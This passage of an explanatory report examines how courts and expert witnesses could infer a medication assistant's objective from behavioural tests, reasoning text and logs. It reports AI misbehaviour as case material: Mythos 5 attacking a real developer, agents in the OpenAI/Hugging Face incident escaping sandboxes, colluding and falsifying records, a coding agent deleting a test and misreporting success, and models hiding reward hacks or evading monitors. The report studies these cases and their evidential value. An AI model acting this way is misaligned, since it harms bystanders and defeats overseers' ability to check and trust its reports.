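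A judge should demand stronger answers for some claims than for others. Anyone can check on video whether the assistant logs a dose as taken while the tablet is still in the drawer. If the expert says an internal representation of a complete log caused the entries, the judge has to rely on a method few people can check, so the method's error rates matter much more.

### Experts who use AI themselves

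A manufacturer may disclose more logs than a person can read, so the patient's expert will probably use an AI model to search them. An American court has ruled on what such an expert must reveal. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she used "AI as a sieve", and her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select relevant documents.

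In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts that she or her team used for her report. The law firm Dechert says this appears to be the first federal decision of its kind. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and set a deadline of 18 December. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he also reasoned that federal procedure requires an expert's report to include the basis for the opinions, and that the prompts that determined which documents she reviewed were part of that basis. The group had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts, so a complete record may no longer exist.

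The ruling does not bind any European court, but its reasoning is persuasive. If an expert prompts a model to find "evenings when the assistant ignored the user", the expert may never see the evenings when the assistant behaved well. Expert witnesses should save the prompts, the model version and the full output, and read a random sample of the logs the model rejected. If 30 of 500 rejected logs are relevant, the search missed too much. German procedure requires court-appointed experts to name people who contributed substantially to their work. That rule does not mention software, so a judge who wants this information about an AI tool should ask for it when appointing the expert.

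An expert's prompts can also reveal bias. After an explosion at a Texas factory killed three people, victims sued 3M and others in a case that Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, values at $61 million. An expert for 3M prepared his report with ChatGPT, and one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80 per cent of the report. Whatever the true share, a prompt that specifies the conclusion fails the first of the six questions, because the expert was looking for support for that conclusion instead of testing it.

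### How descriptions of agency affect blame

An expert who says the model "decided to deceive" the patient may influence the court in a way that a count of false entries would not. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked roughly 160 people in the UK and the US to judge an invented case in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

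| What participants read | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI once it had chosen the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. These shifts could be rational, because the three stories describe different events. A user who orders a crime deserves more blame than one who asks for money. To isolate the effect of an expert's language, researchers would have to describe the same events in different words. In another of the experiments, participants also considered the developer an important cause. When the developer was included, they attributed less to the user but not to the AI.

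An AI system cannot pay compensation, so any blame placed on it has to be reassigned to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a harmful weight-loss plan. At first, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Participants who had blamed the AI moved some of that blame to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

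The patient is both the victim and the user, and under the directive a court may reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. Her expert could therefore make her position worse by presenting the model as an independent agent. The risk is probably smaller in Europe, where judges decide most product cases. Even Ireland removed juries from most personal injury cases in 1988. Neither experiment tested judges, who have legal training and must give reasons, so we don't know how large any effect on them would be. An expert can reduce the risk by telling the court that "in 80 of 100 trials, the assistant logged the dose while the tablet was in the drawer", and by stating what any further claim about an objective predicts.

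## What behavioural tests can show about an objective

If the patient's expert gets access to the right version of the assistant, the simplest experiment is to recreate the patient's evening. The expert loads the same weights, system prompt and household memory, connects a working sensor, leaves a tablet in the drawer and records what the assistant writes in the log. This is a behavioural evaluation, a test used to infer something about a model from what it does in chosen situations.

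### Running the evening again

One run is not enough, because a model of this kind usually picks its output partly at random, so the same conditions can produce different results. Suppose the expert does 100 runs with a working sensor and 100 with a sensor that wrongly reports an empty drawer. If the assistant makes 80 false entries in the first set, a misread drawer cannot be the only fault. If it makes none in the first set and 100 in the second, the manufacturer's explanation becomes much more plausible. Some doubt would remain, because the expert's tests may have left out something that mattered that evening, such as a low battery or a conversation from the week before.

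Researchers have investigated a real incident in much the same way. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task covered only a simulated network, but the model also tried to get malicious code into the software of a real developer outside the test. While doing so, it described the developer as simulated. Either it mistakenly believed this, or it would have gone ahead even if it had known the developer was real.

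In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before an attack. They made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet, to see whether it would still attack. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

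Missing information therefore doesn't explain the attack. But the explicit ban made a large difference, which counts against the idea that the model followed a fixed routine regardless of what it read.

The patient's expert could edit the household memory in the same way. The edits might start with a camera reading that shows the tablet, continue with the user saying "I haven't taken it yet", and end with an instruction never to log a dose still in the drawer. If the assistant merely lacked information, it should stop making false entries early in that series.

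### Telling one objective from another

A false entry on the original evening has at least four possible explanations. The model might be pursuing a complete log, entries that read "taken" (which is what the manufacturer scored), or the route that ends the evening's task in the fewest steps. Or it might have no such goal and mishandle one type of drawer signal. Repeating the same evening 10,000 times cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the entry would be the same under all four. The coin experiment had the same problem until the researchers moved the coin.

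The expert therefore has to change one feature at a time and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. A particularly useful feature to change is whether an honest entry can leave the assistant's task incomplete. Suppose that in the product as sold, a "taken" entry closes the evening's task but a "not taken" entry leaves it open. The expert can build a second version in which either entry closes the task. The tablet, the drawer and the user stay the same, but a model that pursues a complete log no longer needs a false entry to get one.

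The table shows what each explanation predicts for the number of false entries.

| Change to the original evening | Complete log | "Taken" entries | Fewest steps | Mishandled signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not taken" also closes the task | Fewer | No change | Fewer | No change |
| Logging "taken" requires many extra steps | No change | No change | Fewer | No change |
| The drawer signal arrives in another format | No change | No change | No change | Fewer |

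Suppose the false entries fall from 80 in 100 to 12 in 100 with the first change, but stay at 78 and 81 with the other two. Of the four explanations, only the pursuit of a complete log fits these results. The remaining 12 false entries are not very surprising, because an objective of only completing the log does not favour honest entries over false ones.

If none of the changes had made a difference, the result would be consistent with the model pursuing "taken" entries, but also with any cause missing from the list. The expert would then need a situation in which pursuing "taken" entries would lead to distinctive behaviour. For example, a doctor could cancel the evening tablet, so that the correct entry is "cancelled". A model that pursues "taken" entries would still log the tablet as "taken".

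Tests will always leave more than one possible goal. "Close the task" fits the invented results as well as "complete the log" does, because in these tests the two happen together. The expert can stop testing when the remaining goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation that matters to the case. If both goals lead to a false entry whenever a user puts a tablet aside, the court does not have to choose between them.

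Changing one feature at a time also misses faults that occur only when two features are present together, such as a late hour and a missed dose the day before. Ten features that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and one-at-a-time testing covers 11 of them. The expert should also test some random combinations and repeat any that produce a false entry, in case the first result was a fluke.

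The tests need comparisons too. If the supplier's original model makes false entries in 75 of 100 runs, the manufacturer's scoring of the log probably did not create the problem. If the assistant logs "taken" at nine o'clock whether or not the tablet has gone, it may be running on a timer. The expert will notice this only by including evenings when the entry should come earlier or later.

### How many runs are enough

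If the assistant fails in k of n independent runs, the measured failure rate is p = k/n. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 80 false entries in 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 72 to 88 per cent. If many experts repeated the test and calculated an interval the same way, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

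A small number of runs gives a wide interval. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, with an interval from about 9 to 33 per cent. Nine failures show that the behaviour can recur under those conditions, but 43 runs are too few to tell whether it happens in one run in ten or one in three.

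The formula stops working when there are no failures, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the expert had proved that the product never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *rule of three*: the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

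| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

A manufacturer could test 1,000 evenings before launch, see no false entry and honestly report a clean result, even if its product had a fault that occurs on one evening in 10,000. In 100,000 homes, that fault would produce ten false entries every evening, or 3,650 a year. Großmann likewise says that rare failures in AI systems can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

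The expert can use far fewer test runs by testing only evenings when the tablet is left in the drawer. If users leave it there on 5 evenings in 100, and the fault occurs only then, a rate of one false entry in 10,000 evenings overall means one in 500 of those evenings. About 1,500 runs of such evenings have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault, compared with about 30,000 runs of ordinary evenings. When a manufacturer cites a large number of successful tests, the patient's lawyer should ask how many of them involved a tablet left in the drawer.

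It also matters whether the runs are independent. An expert who runs each of ten evenings 100 times has tested only ten situations in 1,000 runs. If the fault depends mainly on the situation, the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,000, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 per cent.

Complaints from real homes raise a different difficulty, because a court can't work out a failure rate from them without knowing how many times the failure could have occurred. Twelve reports of false entries could come from 50 evenings with an untouched tablet or from five million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about how much people used a system, and under what conditions, may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start.

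Where records exist, researchers can measure failures in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. In one session, the agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. This closely resembles a false dose entry, but the rate for coding agents cannot be used as the assistant's rate.

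### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the laboratory as in a home. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has grown since.

In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

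A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The same objection would apply to an expert witness who told a court only that the model "was aware of the test".

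Two recent experiments measured a change in behaviour, and their results look contradictory. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they often took improper shortcuts, then added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The newer model's rate of shortcuts fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older model's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

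Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, that telling agents about an evaluation did not significantly change their success rates. But telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted those rates substantially, in opposite directions. These findings may be consistent with peralice's result, since peralice's line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose of the test, but the models and tasks also differed.

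In OpenAI's study, all six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave better in tests than in real use, in which case 80 false entries in 100 laboratory runs would understate the danger. The manufacturer can use OpenAI's result to argue that the runs overstate the danger, because the assistant took the simulated patient for a puzzle and would have been more careful with a real one.

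When AI models suspect they are being tested, even specialists may be unable to explain why later models behave better. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These later models also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better training. AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had a similar problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment but saw so much evaluation awareness that it drew little from the result, according to the system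 card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

These figures come from some of the world's most capable models. The smaller model in a tablet dispenser may recognise tests much less often, but the expert should check. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether models sabotage safety research, but it also studies how well they distinguish tests from real use. The patient's expert could show the model 50 real evenings and 50 simulated ones and ask which are which. If the model does no better than chance when asked, awareness of being tested becomes a less plausible explanation for the results.

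If the model can tell the simulation from real use, the expert should make the simulation more realistic. Real recordings, used with permission, can supply the voices, pauses and months of routine household memory, so that the expert changes only the drawer. The expert can then add and remove a line about testing, as peralice did, to measure how much suspicion of a test changes the rate of false entries. If the assistant makes 80 false entries without the line and 77 with it, the manufacturer gains little by arguing that the assistant suspected a test.

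### Training to the test

A model can also pass a test because its developer trained it on something similar. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training can improve scores even if it does not contain the answers. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

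Suppose the manufacturer receives complaints and adds 200 practice evenings with a tablet left in the drawer. The next version makes no false entries on such evenings. It may have learned to check whether the user swallowed the dose, or only to record "not taken" when the tablet is still in the drawer. To find out, the expert can have the user take the tablet out and leave it on the kitchen table. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the company runs a fixed set of tests and monitors models in use, while auditors actively search for failures.

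Training on the tests is less of a concern for the patient's version, because its weights stopped changing before anyone designed a test for her case. A digital fingerprint of the file can confirm that the manufacturer has supplied the same weights. For later versions, the expert should lodge some test situations with the court under seal, so that they are on record but the manufacturer cannot train on them.

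### Wording, graders and the product as sold

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how often a model fails. The assistant might make false entries in 80 of 100 runs if the user says "I'll take it later", but in only 15 of 100 if she says "not now". An expert who tried both wordings and reported only one would mislead the court. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that British guidance for public bodies recommends running the same prompt several times and checking similar prompts for inconsistent results. It also discusses a provision of the AI Act that requires testing for consistent performance but does not specify a statistic for agreement between repeated runs. The expert therefore has to choose a set of wordings and justify the choice, preferably by drawing them from what real users say.

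A simple program can answer the central question by comparing the log with the drawer. Other questions, such as whether the assistant misled a user who asked about her last dose, call for judgement. With thousands of conversations to assess, the expert will probably use another AI model as the grader. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are misleading. A grader that detects 90 per cent of misleading conversations finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 honest conversations, that adds 49. Most of the 67 conversations it flags are therefore honest.

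The expert can estimate both rates by having people read a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. In a study of cheating by models, AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found. It still treated its counts as lower limits, since the monitor might have missed some cases. Human readers also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its work looked honest and the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the model's code. For the same reason, a reader who checks the assistant's conversations needs to compare them with the drawer readings.

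The tested system may also differ from the one on sale. AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models, so the nine incidents in 43 runs do not measure how often customers would see one. If the medication assistant contains a separate program that blocks any "taken" entry while the drawer is full, tests of the model alone will exaggerate the danger. The patient still has to show that the fault got past everything the seller had built around the model.

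### The criticism of research on scheming

A model schemes if it covertly pursues a goal that the people responsible for it do not want. Critics doubt that behavioural studies of scheming have shown as much as their headlines suggest. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, were too quick to attribute human traits to animals and lacked a strong theory, and that scheming research risks the same mistakes. In the best-known case from that period, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to converse in sign language until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the video recordings and found that Nim was often copying what his teacher had just signed.

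A control condition can show whether a statement that sounds like a lie is only a stock phrase. Suppose an assistant says "all done for tonight" when the user's tablet is still in the drawer. The expert should check how often it says the same thing when the user has taken the tablet, and when the system prompt never mentions a log. If it ends every evening with the phrase regardless of what happened, the phrase is a routine sign-off, and the court can't infer anything about deception from it.

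A single well-documented case can be valuable, even without a control group, because it proves that a behaviour is possible. The Mythos 5 incident proved that a model could attack a bystander during a test, but it could not show how common such attacks were or why the model made this one.

Newer studies also address some of the criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues followed up one incident by testing eight models in 100 scenarios, and six of the models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They varied what the models knew and counted how often they made the attempt. This is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, and because the rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent across models, it also shows that the scenarios do not produce the behaviour in every model. But they acknowledge that all their evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and that they lacked the training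 data to explain the behaviour with high confidence.

The objection to human terms is stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", but concede that the motivation itself is difficult to analyse. peralice first titled a post "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid" and became less sure after a reader's comment, though the choice of title did not affect the measured rates.

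### Which of the three claims the tests support

Behavioural tests are well suited to assessing the claim that the model repeatedly logs doses as taken while the tablet is still in the drawer, because a few hundred runs can give the court an estimate of how often this happens, with an uncertainty interval.

Behavioural tests can also support the claim that the model's behaviour is best predicted by assuming it aims for a complete log, provided that the expert records the predictions before running the tests. Suppose the expert files 12 new situations with the court, along with what each rival explanation predicts. If the complete-log explanation is right in 11 and the mishandled-signal explanation in four, a judge has good reason to use the first to infer what probably happened on the patient's evening. The inference is weaker the more her evening differed from the tested situations. An expert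 who tested the model only with simulated users living alone should hesitate to extend it to a house where a carer also uses the drawer.

These tests cannot establish that something inside the model represents a complete log and causes the false entries. Two models could make the same entries in all 12 situations, one because it has a single internal representation of a complete log and the other because training reinforced a dozen separate habits. More tests might find a situation in which the two models behave differently. Each further correct prediction would make the separate habits a less plausible explanation but would not rule them out.

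## What a model's reasoning and statements can show

Behavioural tests do not reveal what inside the model produced the false entry, but the assistant may have written down a reason. Many models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning text, before they act. Suppose the manufacturer hands over the reasoning text from the evening of the entry, and it contains the sentence "Tablet still there, but the log has to be complete, so mark as taken." The patient's lawyers would want to open their case with that sentence, but its weight as evidence depends on whether the reasoning it states helped cause the entry.

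### Three records of one evening

The court could have three kinds of record:

- The *action log* lists events. At 21:04 the sensor reported a tablet in the compartment, and at 21:05 the model sent the entry "taken".
- The *reasoning text* is what the model wrote between those two moments.
- A *later answer* is what the model writes when someone questions it. The next morning the patient's daughter asks why it logged the dose, and it replies that the sensor showed an empty compartment.

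Ordinary software writes the action log, so its accuracy does not depend on the model describing itself truthfully. In this example, the action log contradicts the later answer. But the action log would look the same whether the model was pursuing a complete log or had mishandled the drawer signal.

Actions can also be hard to interpret without the reasoning. In a test by AISI, models tried to leave a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the least protected version, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. An expert investigating an accident has an easier task than the monitor, because the expert already knows that something went wrong and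 has weeks to find it.

Reasoning text is more closely connected to the action. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next piece. The sentence about a complete log was therefore part of the assistant's input when it sent the entry "taken". That sentence may have contributed to the entry, or it may have made no difference.

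The expert can test this by rerunning the evening with the sentence changed to "so leave the entry open and remind her again". If false entries fall from 80 in 100 runs to 5, the written reasoning affects what the assistant does. If they fall only to 78, something else determines the entry, and the sentence does little to cause it. Neither result would explain why the model wrote the original sentence.

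By the next morning, the computation that produced the entry is over, and the assistant has its weights, the daughter's question and whatever is in the household memory. Unless that memory includes the reasoning text, the assistant has to work out a reason much as a stranger reading the log would, and a bad sensor is an obvious guess.

### When a model's account of itself is evidence

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement as evidence of the state it reports. The statement must be about the machine that produces it (the reference condition) and causally connected to the reported state (the causation condition). The causation condition comes from the philosophy of testimony. For example, a person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain only if the rain is one of the reasons she made it.

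Šekrst tested this on models' claims about whether they are conscious. She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers had published the training texts and copies of the models saved at many stages of training. She compared 66 copies from early training and three later stages, collected about 90,000 outputs, and searched the training texts for the phrases the models used about themselves.

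The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the enormous amount of text the models first learned from, but common in the small, selected set of example conversations developers later used to turn them into assistants. The trained models' answers also depended heavily on how someone asked. Removing the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the answers more than any rewording of the question did.

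Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better evidence than the affirmations, because both depend on the training text and neither varies with the state in question. Her models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and she did not study goals or court proceedings. "Admissibility" in her subtitle refers to a philosophical standard, not a rule of procedure. But the causation condition applies equally to a dispenser's explanation of why it logged a dose.

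It also suggests an experiment. The expert takes the patient's version of the model and another that logs doses honestly in tests. Both have the same false entry in their stored memory, and the expert asks each 100 times why it made that entry. If about 90 answers from each version blame the sensor, that answer does not depend on the model's objective, so the manufacturer could not use it to support its account. Nor could the patient use a confession that both versions gave equally often.

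A later answer can still be useful in other ways. If the daughter asks whether her mother took the tablet and the assistant says yes, that is a second false statement about the dose, and the family may have relied on it. A confession can also suggest a test that nobody had thought of. If the assistant says that it closes the log early on Sundays, the expert can check the Sunday entries and use those as evidence instead of the confession.

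### What penalties do to reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can stop reflecting its behaviour if the developer trains the text to look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found by accident, in which a training penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty's most visible effect was on the reasoning text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a fuller account in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

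| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases about reward hacking in the reasoning text | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning text did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure measures a 61 per cent fall in the use of certain words, though people sometimes summarise it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the features in the second row are a fair measure of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used words such as "cheat" or "bypass" far less often, so a lawyer who searched the reasoning text for those words would have thought the model was improving.

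In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden during scoring, the amount of such wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google analysed only one small run, not part of any model it released, so the percentages cannot be applied to other models.

How much a court can infer from a model's written reasoning depends on how often the model omits its real reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 false entries come from an assistant that pursues a complete log and 100 from a faulty sensor, and that the reasoning never mentions completing the log when the sensor is to blame. If the assistant omits its reason 11 per cent of the time, 111 of the 200 entries have reasoning that doesn't mention completing the log, and the assistant is responsible for about a tenth of them. If it omits its reason 36 per cent of the time, 136 entries have such reasoning,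 and the assistant is responsible for more than a quarter of them. Reasoning that doesn't mention completing the log favours the manufacturer in both cases, but much less in the second.

The patient's expert should therefore find out whether the supplier or the seller rewarded or penalized the model for its reasoning text during training. A seller that only wanted to stop the assistant from writing impatient remarks about forgetful users might still have taught it to leave things out. The expert should also ask whether the stored text is the model's original output or a summary by another program. If the developer trained the model on example reasoning that always includes "I have checked the drawer", that sentence is weak evidence that the model checked anything, for the same reason that Šekrst distrusts trained denials.

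An incriminating sentence from a model is harder to dismiss if the developer penalised such sentences during training, although it could still be a stock phrase.

### How much a model can leave unwritten

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Bengio, Bloom and colleagues called the chance to read models' reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warns that this may change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and their AISI colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI measured two of these properties directly.

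Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

Both measure a model's ability under instruction. A court would want to know how often models leave out their real reasons in ordinary use, but AISI has no figures on this. The expert also cannot assume that an older model lacked the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its reasoning text than any current model, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

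The 40-minute figure hardly matters for the medication assistant. Reasoning text is most reliable when the model can't do a task without it, such as making a long plan. Marking a dose as taken is one easy step, which even a weak model could do without writing down a reason. The absence of a stated reason is therefore weak evidence here.

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The patient is better placed if she has the sensor readings, because she can see that a full compartment contradicts a "taken" entry without needing the reasoning text. If nobody kept the readings, she has to rely mainly on that text in the kind of case where it is least dependable.

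### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented attempt to infer AI systems' aims from such records followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Agents escaped their isolated environments, exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

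The Hugging Face incident is useful here because several groups tried to explain the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed in ways that experts could also disagree in the patient's case. Hugging Face itself could hardly have claimed compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can claim it, the events came before the directive's starting date, and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

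OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. It also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The third account is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

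| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own systems, the tests and the training runs behind the models | About 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Both companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research |
| Access and redactions | Held all the material and chose what to publish | Six days at OpenAI, without access to the main model; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Relied on what others had disclosed or found |
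| The agents' aim | To cheat on the tests by finding solutions online | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that cheating would pass | Goals that conflicted with human intentions |
| Confidence | Firm about reward hacking; some later experiments are preliminary | Preliminary answers, with many stated doubts | No estimate of how likely or how soon a severe loss of control is |

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and the UN panel drew on the work of both. The three accounts are therefore not independent confirmations, and all three could share any gap in OpenAI's data.

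### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI and the independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, disagree about the agents' immediate aim. OpenAI wrote that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought the attack on Hugging Face was aimed more at understanding the scorer than at stealing answers.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives in the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. The labellers marked 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of other attempts. Most agents were marked with both motives, so these totals cannot settle the disagreement. When the labellers had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.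 The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart because a record of another attempt could help with either.

A court may not have to choose between them, because both fit a broader aim of getting a passing score without doing the task as OpenAI had set it. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness, so that aim was unintended by a standard set before the incident.

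The reasoning text was more useful for explaining behavior that was puzzling from the action logs alone. Within hours, agents had worked out answers that would have passed, yet they kept working for days and tried to falsify their own records. Their reasoning text repeatedly mentioned a scorer that would read the records and reject answers obtained by cheating, but no such check existed. An investigator with only the action logs would have struggled to guess that the agents were preparing for one.

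The agents' actions support this explanation. They warned newcomers not to look at the worked-out answers, which makes sense only if looking could count against them. This kind of agreement between what a model writes and what it does is much better evidence than a striking sentence in one transcript.

One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised that their behaviour was unintended, but few held back because of it.

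The absence of a statement is harder to interpret. The investigators' scans found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to deceiving automatic checks. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning text, so the pressure that distorted Google's run should have been weaker. The absence of such reasoning is therefore more informative than it would be for a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning. But the investigators did not rule out that their scans had missed stronger cases.

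### Were the action logs accurate?

The two investigations also appear to conflict on a more basic question, whether agents managed to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent of their set. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they thought subtler ones could have escaped them.

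Both statements could be true if OpenAI was referring to different logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before its publication, and checking it was not part of their task. In a lawsuit, an expert could ask OpenAI which files each statement concerns, and compare those files with copies on a system the agents could not reach.

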